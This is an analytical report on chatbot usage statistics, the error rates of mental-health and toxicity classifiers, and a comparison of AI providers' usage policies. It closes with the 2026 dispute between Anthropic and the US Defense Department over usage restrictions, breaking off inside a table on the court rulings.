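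Both can be true, because the survey counts people and Anthropic counts conversations. Suppose that each conversation has the same small chance, q, of being about companionship. The chance that a person has had at least one such conversation after n conversations is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 0.5% and n at 100, this comes to 39%. Someone who has three conversations a day would reach 100 conversations in about five weeks.

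In practice a few people account for many of the sensitive conversations, so the share of people is smaller than the formula predicts. Participants in the health study had about 12 health conversations each on average, and about one in five was high-risk. If the risk were spread evenly, about 93% of users would have received at least one high-risk reply, but only 52% to 62% did, depending on the country. Converting a share of conversations into a share of people is therefore guesswork unless the researchers can follow individual users, which Anthropic did not do in its study of affective use.

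Other surveys show the same gap. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their chat histories and answered questions, and 45% reported using the chatbot for medical advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet make significant emotional or social use of AI. A Rithm Project survey cited in Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) found that 18% of American teenagers use AI for personal and relational support.

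These percentages depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it. A teenager who tried a companion once out of curiosity may count the same as one who talks to it every night. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half of Gallup's respondents had used AI only a few times or not at all in the past month. People may also understate their use. *The Rise of AI Companions* found more companionship in donated chats than users' stated reasons for using the service suggested. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or using AI had made them lonelier.

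Teenagers commonly use AI for schoolwork, but this use is poorly measured. The Digital Wellness Lab's *See what happens when we amplify youth voices* reports that learning and research were the main uses of AI among nearly 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 surveyed in the United States, Brazil and France. Tutoring and teaching made up about a tenth of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, but that sample excluded anyone who gave an age under 18. Neither result measures cheating. A request for an essay on *Macbeth* looks the same whether the student plans to hand it in or compare it with their own, and whether either is allowed may depend on the teacher's rules.

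A provider should use the share of users to decide whether it needs protections for lonely teenagers, and the share of messages to estimate how many replies a new filter would check.

### Suicidal planning, psychosis and emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI published both kinds of share for its most alarming categories. It had worked with mental health clinicians to define warning signs in detail, then estimated how often those signs appeared in ChatGPT conversations.

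| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the three rows would count some people more than once. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

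The other two rows allow a rough estimate of how much each affected person writes. If a share a of users is affected, each affected user sends k relevant messages a week, and the average user sends m messages of any kind, then

share of messages = a × k / m.

ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had roughly 700 million weekly users, so m was about 26. For psychosis or mania, k is then 26 × 0.01 / 0.07, or nearly four messages a week. For emotional attachment, it is about five. These are averages, and a small group of people could be writing hundreds of such messages. But they suggest that a provider looking at one message at a time will often have little evidence to judge from.

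Percentages this small still represent a great many people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT’s mental health safeguards* works out what this means for suicidal planning:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

How far to trust that number depends on the classifier's mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms, but gives no error rates with its estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.15% is simply the share of users the classifier flagged, with no correction for errors. Call this share s. As before, r is recall, here the share of affected users the classifier catches, and f is the share of unaffected users it flags by mistake. Rearranging the earlier formula for the flagged share gives the true share of affected users:

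p = (s − f) / (r − f).

If the classifier catches 90% of affected users and wrongly flags one unaffected user in 2,000, then p = (0.0015 − 0.0005) / (0.9 − 0.0005), which is about 0.11%, or 889,000 people. Other error rates give very different answers:

| Unaffected users flagged by mistake | People affected, if recall is 90% | People affected, if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 million | 2.4 million |
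| 1 in 2,000 | 889,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 445,000 | 802,000 |
| 1 in 700 | 64,000 | 115,000 |

The classifier flags the same 1.2 million people in every cell of the table. At one false alarm per 1,000 users, about 800,000 of them are not affected.

At 26 messages per user each week, the classifier would wrongly flag about one user in 1,000 even if it mislabelled only one innocent message in 26,000.

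There is a case for having a policy on suicidal users whichever cell is right, because even the lowest figure is 64,000 people a week. The error rate matters much more for deciding what to do about a flagged user, because showing a crisis line's number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but calling the police to their home could do a lot.

Inferring a person's mental state from how they write is even less reliable. Sehgal and colleagues trained models to predict which participants had at least moderate symptoms of depression. Of the people their best model flagged, 34% had such symptoms, and it missed about half of the participants who had them. Choosing people at random would have been right 25% of the time, since a quarter of all participants had such symptoms. The researchers concluded that the method was not good enough for screening.

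### Sexual and abusive content in public chat logs

Researchers outside the companies have also published large collections of conversations, though the two best known are now mostly of historical interest. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 models and compare them side by side without registering. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful content, flagged at least one message in 54,427 of the conversations, or 5.4%. It flagged 33,968 for sexual content, 21,167 for harassment and 863 for self-harm, some in more than one category. The researchers found that it had missed many harmful conversations, so the true share was probably higher.

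For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account needed, to users who agreed to let them publish the chats. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, and the collection has since grown to about 3.2 million. OpenAI's researchers used WildChat to check their labels for ChatGPT messages, and Anthropic used it to test its definitions of affective use.

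The WildChat researchers ran two classifiers over the original million conversations. OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages as toxic, and Detoxify flagged 8.12%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers read messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier was missing many toxic messages.

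The overlap between the two classifiers gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Detoxify caught 3.73 of the 6.05 percentage points that Moderation flagged, or about 62%. If it also caught 62% of all toxic messages, the 8.12% it flagged implies a true share of 8.12% / 0.62, or about 13%. This assumes that the two classifiers make mistakes independently and raise few false alarms. Neither assumption is quite right, but the calculation shows how far off a single classifier's count can be.

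Nearly 90% of the user messages that Moderation flagged in WildChat were sexual, while Anthropic reports that romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of conversations. These figures differ for several reasons.

The free sites attracted unusual users. Zhao and colleagues warn that anonymity may have drawn people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service that requires an account. Links to WildChat also circulated on Reddit forums, which may have brought in many people from the same few communities. On the LMSYS site, many visitors came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reanalysed 777,453 of the site's English conversations and found that they tend to open with explicit or adversarial prompts.

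The studies also counted different things. Anthropic removed requests for stories before it looked for roleplay, so a request to Claude for an erotic short story would not count toward its figure. In WildChat, the same request would probably be flagged as sexual. Writing was the most common use there, at 61.9% of a sample of English conversations.

"Toxic" also doesn't mean "forbidden". Moderation and Detoxify are built to detect content like insults, threats and sexual language. Both could miss a polite phishing email, and either might flag a woman's description of how her husband threatened her. The WildChat and LMSYS figures therefore give little information about fraud or malware, which usage policies also forbid.

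*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection, has nearly the opposite bias. It contains 142,808 conversations that people made public through share links on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, up to October 2025. Moderation flagged 2.9% of users' messages, ranging from 1.3% on Perplexity to 4.0% on Grok. Yan and colleagues note that this is less than half of WildChat's 6.05% and slightly below the 3.08% for LMSYS. But the LMSYS figure comes from a sample of only 1,000 examples, so the difference from ShareChat could easily be chance.

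ShareChat's users didn't know that researchers would read their conversations, so they had no reason to behave better than usual while chatting. But they decided afterwards which chats to share, and few people would post a link to a conversation about their own suicidal thoughts or sexual fantasies. The collection therefore probably understates how common such conversations are.

The way a service responds also affects what people ask of it. Anthropic writes that its very low figure for romantic and sexual roleplay, 0.1%, reflects Claude's training to discourage such roleplay, and people who want it have presumably learned to go elsewhere. Anthropic also already banned sexually explicit content when it measured the figure, so the 0.1% doesn't show how many people would use the service this way if the rules allowed it, or how many would mind a ban.

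## What the written policies refuse

Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit content is one of dozens of rules in its usage policy, and other developers set different limits. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found that in April 2024 Meta and the French company Mistral prohibited sexual content only if it involved prostitution or sexual violence. OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten their rules, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest. It still gives the widest view of how much policies vary, and it shows why the number of rules is a poor measure of how strict a company is.

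### Thirty policies in April 2024

Klyman took each developer's list of forbidden uses from its terms of service or, if there was no list there, from the licence of its main model or from separate guidelines. Klyman read all 30 policies line by line and found 127 distinct restrictions, then reread them and marked each policy 1 or 0 for every restriction, giving a 1 only where the wording was nearly identical.

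Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 of the 127 restrictions. OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere had 46 each, Meta had 44, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Misinformation or disinformation appeared by name in 26 policies, but child sexual abuse or other harm to children in only 21. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. The numbers are weak evidence for that, because all 30 developers banned content that breaks the law. Their lawyers may have seen little need to name a serious crime separately, whereas a developer that wants to ban legal misinformation has to name it.

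Developers of open-weight models listed 24.5 restrictions on average, and the others listed 20. This difference could easily be chance, because the lists varied so much in length and there were only 12 developers in one group and 18 in the other. Klyman suggests two other explanations: a developer has less to lose from a ban it can't enforce anyway, and many open-weight developers use a standard licence with a long list of restrictions.

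Klyman also measured how alike the policies were, as the share of the 127 restrictions on which two policies had the same mark, whether 1 or 0. If one policy has a restrictions, another has b, and they have c in common, then

agreement = 1 − (a + b − 2c) / 127.

This measure makes short policies look alike. The Technology Innovation Institute had six restrictions and the American company Together had seven, so they would score 0.90 even if they shared none. Anthropic and the institute could not score above 0.50 even if Anthropic's list contained all six of the institute's restrictions.

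Length explains only part of the difference. Anthropic scored below 0.6 with each of the six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service distributed, including Cohere. If Anthropic's list had contained all 46 of Cohere's restrictions, the two would have scored 0.82. A score below 0.6 means that at least 14 of those restrictions were missing from Anthropic's list or worded differently. A cloud company that hosts models from both would have to enforce two sets of rules or apply the stricter rule to everyone in each case. Klyman found little evidence that such companies enforce developers' separate policies.

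| Restriction named in the policy, April 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning or lobbying | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Legal and financial advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promotion of eating disorders | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Training on outputs, or building a competing service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

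A "No" means only that the policy didn't name the use. Some entries quickly went out of date. Anthropic added disordered eating to its policy that June, and OpenAI's current policy names it too.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu had bans that the American companies lacked, such as those on "subverting state power" and damaging the honour of the state. An essay arguing for the end of one-party rule would presumably break them. The two companies took this wording from Chinese regulators, who listed 31 risks that developers must guard against. China also requires providers to warn or suspend users who break the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies, but Klyman notes that it doesn't require them to enforce the policies or forbid any particular use.

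Some developers released models without a usage policy. Microsoft released Phi-2 and xAI released Grok-1 under ordinary software licences that don't restrict use. Both were open-weight models, so this doesn't show what the two companies allowed on services they hosted.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic agree

Both companies' current policies took effect in November 2026, Anthropic's on the 12th and OpenAI's on the 20th. Both forbid child sexual abuse material, weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud, and intimate images of people who have not consented to them.

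Anthropic and OpenAI both ban child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images, and report what they find to the authorities. Anthropic also forbids sexualising minors in fiction or roleplay, and OpenAI forbids sexual roleplay involving minors, so a writer's purpose makes no difference.

Whether Anthropic allows hacking depends on whether the system's owner has agreed to it. An administrator may ask Claude to look for weaknesses in her own company's server, but not in a competitor's. Anthropic also allows work within the scope of a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws.

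The weapons rules go beyond weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's one-line rule forbids developing, procuring or using weapons of any kind. Anthropic's six clauses cover illegal sales, software for aiming and firing, and fitting weapons to drones. A lawful gunmaker who used either service to design a rifle would break its rules.

Both companies also forbid promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm. Anthropic gives "soliciting methods" as an example, so a suicidal person who asks Claude how to die breaks Anthropic's policy. Klyman objects to such rules, arguing that holding users responsible makes sense for someone who wants to spread material promoting self-harm, but not for a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help. Providers could avoid this problem by forbidding customers to encourage self-harm in others, and handling people at risk through how the model responds to them.

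The overlap between the two companies' policies is a reasonable starting point for a new policy, but it's weak evidence that the rules work. The companies operate under many of the same laws and can read each other's policies, so they could have written the same list without measuring what any of the bans achieved.

### Where they differ

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual content involving only consenting adults | No general ban | Banned |
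| Political campaigning and lobbying | Banned | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive |
| Real-money gambling | Banned | No specific ban |
| Inferring people's emotions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned everywhere, with the same exceptions |
| Rating people by their social behaviour | Banned | Banned without notice or consent |
| Police decisions about whom to investigate or arrest | Needs OpenAI's approval | Banned |
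| Schoolwork | Academic dishonesty banned | Plagiarism and unauthorised or unattributed AI-assisted work banned |
| Cruelty to the model | No rule | Banned if sustained and needless |

A novelist who asks Claude for an explicit love scene between two adults breaks Anthropic's policy, which makes no exception for fiction in its section on sexual content. OpenAI's policy forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, sexual content involving minors, and showing sexual material to minors, but it doesn't forbid an ordinary love scene. OpenAI's Model Spec governs whether ChatGPT will write the scene.

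Anthropic's policy on politics is more permissive than OpenAI's. OpenAI forbids "any use" for campaigning or lobbying, even if it is honest, although the clause appears under a heading about manipulating and deceiving people. Anthropic would allow a town council candidate to use its AI for a leaflet about bus fares, unless the candidate lied in it, invented an endorsement or published it through a fake local newspaper.

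A complete ban on campaigning is easier to apply than a ban on deception, because a model or a reviewer can usually recognise a campaign leaflet from its text. Deception is much harder to recognise. If a candidate asks Claude for five short articles about bus fares, Claude can't tell whether she will publish them under her own name or under five invented ones. But a complete ban also prevents honest candidates who can't afford a copywriter from getting help.

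OpenAI's entire gambling rule is "real money gambling". Using an AI agent to place bets presumably breaks it. It's less clear whether a licensed bookmaker may use ChatGPT to help customers who have forgotten their passwords. Anthropic addresses such cases by stating that its policy doesn't exclude any industry as such, provided the particular use complies.

Anthropic's rule on schoolwork depends on the teacher's instructions, which Claude can't see. A student who hands in an essay written with Claude's help breaks the policy if the teacher has forbidden AI, and complies if the teacher allows it and the student acknowledges the help. The rule may therefore influence honest students, but Claude can hardly use it to decide which requests to refuse.

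### Bans, conditions and prior approval

The two companies' rules take three forms. Some uses are banned outright, whatever the customer does to reduce the risk. Others are allowed for any customer who takes certain precautions. A few require the provider's approval first.

Anthropic's main set of conditions covers recommendations about individual people in eleven areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and professional credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and non-criminal disputes. Employment includes hiring and setting shifts. The person who reviews a recommendation must have relevant training or experience and the authority to change it, and remains responsible for the result. The person affected must be told that AI was involved.

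OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in a similar list of areas, plus critical infrastructure, product safety components and national security. The clause does not require customers to notify the person affected.

Anthropic's conditions can require much less human review than OpenAI's. Anthropic waives review where the law permits and the outcome is wholly favourable to the individual, such as when an insurer pays a claim in full. OpenAI makes no such exception. If an insurer handles 10,000 claims a day and pays 8,000 of them in full, it must review 2,000 under Anthropic's policy, while OpenAI's wording appears to require a review of all 10,000. Anthropic's exception lets reviewers focus on decisions where a mistake would hurt the customer, but it also removes a check on fraudulent claims.

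In 2026 Anthropic added conditions for machines that could injure somebody and that Claude controls without a person approving each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and the equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. Limits on speed, force or dose must be built into the equipment or a separate controller, so telling Claude to move a robotic arm gently isn't enough. Household devices are exempt if the worst they can cause is discomfort or inconvenience.

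One weakness of conditions is that the provider usually can't see whether the customer meets them. Anthropic requires reviewers to examine a recommendation "meaningfully", but its logs end when Claude's answer leaves its servers. They wouldn't show that a recruiter had approved 300 rejections in ten minutes, an average of two seconds each.

The reason a company chose one form of rule over another can also be unclear. Anthropic allows customers to use Claude to recommend the outcome of an asylum claim, as long as a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the applicant knows about the AI. But it doesn't allow Claude to suggest whether the police should detain a suspect, even if an experienced officer reviews the suggestion, though wrongly refusing an asylum claim can do at least as much harm as wrongly detaining someone overnight.

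OpenAI would consider the police use individually. It requires its own approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and it may exempt particular partners from some of its other bans. It considers the partner, the intended use, and the safeguards and commitments that come with the request. Any exemption covers only the approved partner and use. Anthropic may also set different restrictions in contracts with government customers, and it loosens some filters for users with verified access.

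Outsiders can't learn from the published policies who has such an exemption or what its terms are. Klyman noted in 2024 that regulators and the public may misunderstand what is allowed if the real terms are in private contracts. Military contracts, which have since led to public disputes, are the clearest example.

### Advice about an eviction

The effect of rules on professional advice depends heavily on whom a policy binds. In April 2024, eight of the 30 developers restricted medical advice, and five, including Google and Meta, restricted legal and financial advice. A tenant who receives an eviction notice, for example, might want legal advice on whether it is valid.

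OpenAI's rule on licensed advice applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give tailored advice to others, so it doesn't apply to the tenant if he asks ChatGPT. The October 2025 wording, which the blog Practice Source quoted, concerned "tailored advice that requires a license" and gave law and medicine as examples. Some lawyers mistook it for a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. The current version is much harder to misread that way.

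Anthropic is less clear about a tenant who asks Claude. It applies its requirements to anyone who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation, which includes advising an individual on a specific legal matter. Taken literally, this would require the tenant to have a qualified person review Claude's answer before relying on it. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, since its *Usage policy update* (2025) described the requirements as applying when a business puts the model's output in front of consumers. The 2026 text would be clearer if it stated that people asking about their own affairs need no reviewer.

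A housing charity that offers tenants a chatbot falls under both companies' rules. If the chatbot runs on Claude, it can explain how much notice the law requires, because Anthropic exempts general information. If it tells a tenant that his own notice is invalid because it came ten days late, it is giving legal advice, and a qualified person has to check the answer before the tenant sees it. That person needs a licence if local law requires one for such advice. The charity also has to tell tenants, at the start of a session or in the chatbot's interface, that they are talking to an AI.

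If 1,000 tenants a day ask about their own notices and each answer takes five minutes to check, meeting this condition would take the charity about 83 hours of qualified work a day. The charity would probably restrict the chatbot to general information, which is safer but leaves tenants to work out how the law applies to them.

To use the models behind ChatGPT, the charity needs "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI doesn't specify what involvement is appropriate. It could mean that a lawyer checks every answer, or that a lawyer designs the chatbot and reads a sample of its replies each week. The second arrangement would make the service affordable, but the charity can't be sure that OpenAI would accept it. OpenAI also forbids the charity from presenting the chatbot as a qualified lawyer.

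If the tenant hires a lawyer who uses Claude to draft the defence, the lawyer's own review meets most of Anthropic's requirements, and internal research and drafting are exempt. But the lawyer must tell the tenant about the AI before giving him a document to sign or file, a disclosure that OpenAI's rule doesn't require.

Anthropic lists ending a tenancy as a high-risk decision, so a property company that uses Claude to choose which tenants to evict must have a qualified person review each choice and must tell the tenants that it uses AI. OpenAI requires human review of such decisions but not disclosure.

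Medical advice works in much the same way under both policies. Anthropic lets Claude explain a diagnosis that a doctor has already given, as long as it doesn't add a new recommendation. Many questions about test results are close to the limit of this exemption. For example, it covers explaining what a doctor meant by "mild anaemia" but not telling the patient to start taking iron tablets.

### Rules against rivals and resellers

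Some rules in usage policies protect the provider's business. A company can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a method called distillation, and so gain some of that model's abilities without paying for the original research. In 2024, six of the 30 developers banned training other models on their outputs, and another 16 banned using their models to build a competing service.

OpenAI justifies its current rule by saying that a capable model needs safeguards in proportion to its risks, and that training on OpenAI's outputs can transfer the capabilities without the safeguards. For example, a developer could copy a model's knowledge of chemistry from thousands of harmless answers and never train the new model to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent.

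The rule doesn't match that reason very well. It applies to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's models or services, so it depends on whether the new model competes with them. A rival with excellent safeguards needs OpenAI's permission, while a company that trains a specialised model for its own laboratory may not need it, however weak its safeguards are. In OpenAI's defence, a general-purpose competitor is the kind of model most likely to acquire a wide range of dangerous abilities, but the same wording would suit a company that cared only about its market share.

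OpenAI's rule covers much more than copying answers. Suppose a start-up has GPT compare pairs of replies from the start-up's own chatbot and pick the better one. The start-up may publish the results as a benchmark. But if it uses them to train the chatbot as a substitute for ChatGPT, it breaks the policy, and so does a contractor who sells it the comparisons for that purpose. The results of a legitimate evaluation can therefore become forbidden training data later, if someone else trains on them.

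Anthropic's rule is shorter and, as written, broader. It forbids using outputs to train any AI model without authorisation, so a business would need permission to train even a small spam filter on Claude's labels, though the filter wouldn't compete with Claude. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already banned the practice, listing it under "abusive or fraudulent content" with phishing and malware. Neither version gives a separate safety reason for the ban.

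Providers have similarly mixed motives for restricting resale. OpenAI now requires approval for intermediaries that give other people direct access to its models, such as a service that forwards each request to whichever company's model is cheapest. An app that only uses a model for one of its features doesn't need approval. According to 新浪网's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, partners must also adopt safeguards consistent with OpenAI's own standards. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including through services that route requests through consumer subscriptions.

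There is a good safety argument for these rules. If 5,000 people reach a model through one intermediary's account, the provider may see a single customer with an unusual mix of requests. It can't easily tell that one of the 5,000 has spent a week working on malware, and closing the account would cut off everyone else. The rules also stop people from buying a flat-rate subscription and reselling access for less than the API costs. A drafter who wants the rule to serve safety could make approval depend on whether the intermediary identifies its users and passes on reports of abuse, and leave prices to the commercial contract.

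### How the rules have changed

OpenAI began with much tighter control over what customers built. In 2021 it prohibited apps that generated tweets or Instagram posts, and published detailed requirements for individual kinds of application. By March 2022 it had organised its rules around a procedure called App Review. That October it stopped making developers wait for approval if they complied with its policies, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. From then on it relied on automated and manual monitoring.

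Three weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Reviewing each use in advance would have been impractical, because the service soon had hundreds of millions of users, most of whom could not have described their use beforehand. Monitoring lets OpenAI admit far more people, but OpenAI then discovers harmful uses only after they have begun. The 2026 approval rules bring back prior review for a few customers whose use could affect many other people. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists these requirements next to changes on training, children and high-stakes uses, but cites no usage figures or incidents as the reason.

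Anthropic has explained its changes more fully. Its 2023 policy had one list of prohibited uses for everyone, which included betting on sports, and another for businesses, which included automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced a single set of prohibitions for all users and a new category of high-risk uses. Decisions about credit, jobs and housing moved into that category, so businesses could use Claude for them if a qualified professional reviewed the result. The new policy dropped the rule against sports betting. Anthropic also began to let businesses build products for minors, such as tutoring apps, if they added safety features and disclosed that they used AI.

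The rule on politics has changed most often. In 2023 Anthropic banned campaigning and lobbying by businesses. In 2024 it extended the ban to everybody and specified that it covered using Claude to advocate for a candidate, party, issue or position. Taken literally, that would have covered a student's speech in favour of longer library hours. A year later Anthropic narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive activity and the targeting of voters, because users had complained that the broader rule got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It published no figures on how many legitimate requests the old rule had affected.

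Misuse has led to changes in the other direction. When Anthropic added a section on hacking in 2025, it pointed to malware and cyberattacks described in its first threat report. For the 2026 revision, it cited new patterns in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already had rules against this in several sections, and it has now combined them in one section on deceptive campaigns. The new section also covers planting misleading material where search engines and AI systems will find it.

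These explanations show that evidence of misuse influences Anthropic's written policies, but not how much difference the new wording makes, since the people running fake news sites were breaking the old rules too. A clearer rule is more likely to help honest marketing firms, which can now check whether a particular campaign is allowed.

Anthropic describes most of the 2026 changes as clarifications of rules it already enforced. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, points out that the changes still matter to companies building on Claude, because a client or a legal department can now hold those companies to the explicit text. For example, Anthropic now forbids tracking people without their consent, whether the data is collected in real time or was collected earlier. An employer that searches last year's chat messages to follow one worker's contacts can no longer argue that the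 ban covers only live monitoring.

Other changes are hard to call clarifications. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the new version with the one from September 2025. The earlier version let Anthropic restrict an account if "we learn" that the customer has broken the rules, and the new one lets it do so if "we suspect" that the customer may have. Anthropic also added warnings to the list of actions it may take. The new wording doesn't show whether Anthropic will now act on weaker evidence or always acted on suspicion and has only now written that down.

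Anthropic also loosened some rules in the same revision. Automatically published news and other media content, which had needed human review and disclosure since 2024, is no longer on the high-risk list. Anthropic also removed the ban on targeting voters by their personal profiles. Since 12 November 2026, a party has been allowed to use Claude to tailor honest letters to individual voters, provided it obtained their data properly. If the number of political violations falls after that date, the new definition may account for part of the fall.

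## Disputes that pushed providers to refuse less or more

Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with government customers, and it had already dropped many of its usual ones for the US military. In early 2026 the two sides disagreed over two that remained. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human involvement. The resulting lawsuits produced an unusually detailed record of how a provider and a customer negotiate over a refused use.

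### The last two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the relationship. By January 2026 the usage policy for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always contained the two bans.

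For a long time the bans did not worry the Pentagon. One of its agencies vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Lin found that the department identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

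Amodei had different reasons for each ban. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, though that could change as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and that AI allows surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Promising to obey the law doesn't resolve the second worry. For example, an agency might lawfully buy a million people's location records, and lawmakers may not have anticipated that a model could turn them into a profile of each person overnight.

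In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon denied wanting either of the banned uses. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

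If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who decides whether a particular operation falls under a ban. For example, a drone that loses radio contact and continues towards its target may or may not count as autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to make such judgements itself, under the law. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "veto power" over it.

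Anthropic's willingness to make exceptions seems to have made this worse. Michael told the court that the company's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He described this as a demand for a role in approving operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict those decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

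A supplier may regard such an offer as a concession, but a commander would have to call San Francisco in the middle of an operation to use it. A drafter could avoid this by agreeing exceptions in advance, or by letting a named customer official grant them and report them afterwards. The second option requires much more trust in the customer.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that national security depended on it.

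Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered work unrelated to the military, such as an army boot supplier's use of Claude to answer customer emails.

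On 2 March, Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation, describing Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

In the memo, Michael argued that the risk had grown during the negotiations. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", had used the talks for publicity, and had questioned a military use of its technology that its contract allowed. The last complaint concerned an Anthropic executive's remarks to a contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the later appeal ruling, links the remarks to the operation on 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael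 wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software.

Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use, and the government did not dispute that. Still, the Pentagon had some reason to worry about such a question from a supplier, because a military planner can't easily tell whether an executive is curious, checking compliance with the contract, or preparing to withdraw support.

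Anthropic told the court that, if the government's measures took full effect, its revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. Few customers could cause a provider losses that large for refusing a use.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each in a different court. It sued in San Francisco over one and asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the other. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the San Francisco case went on. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic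 PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
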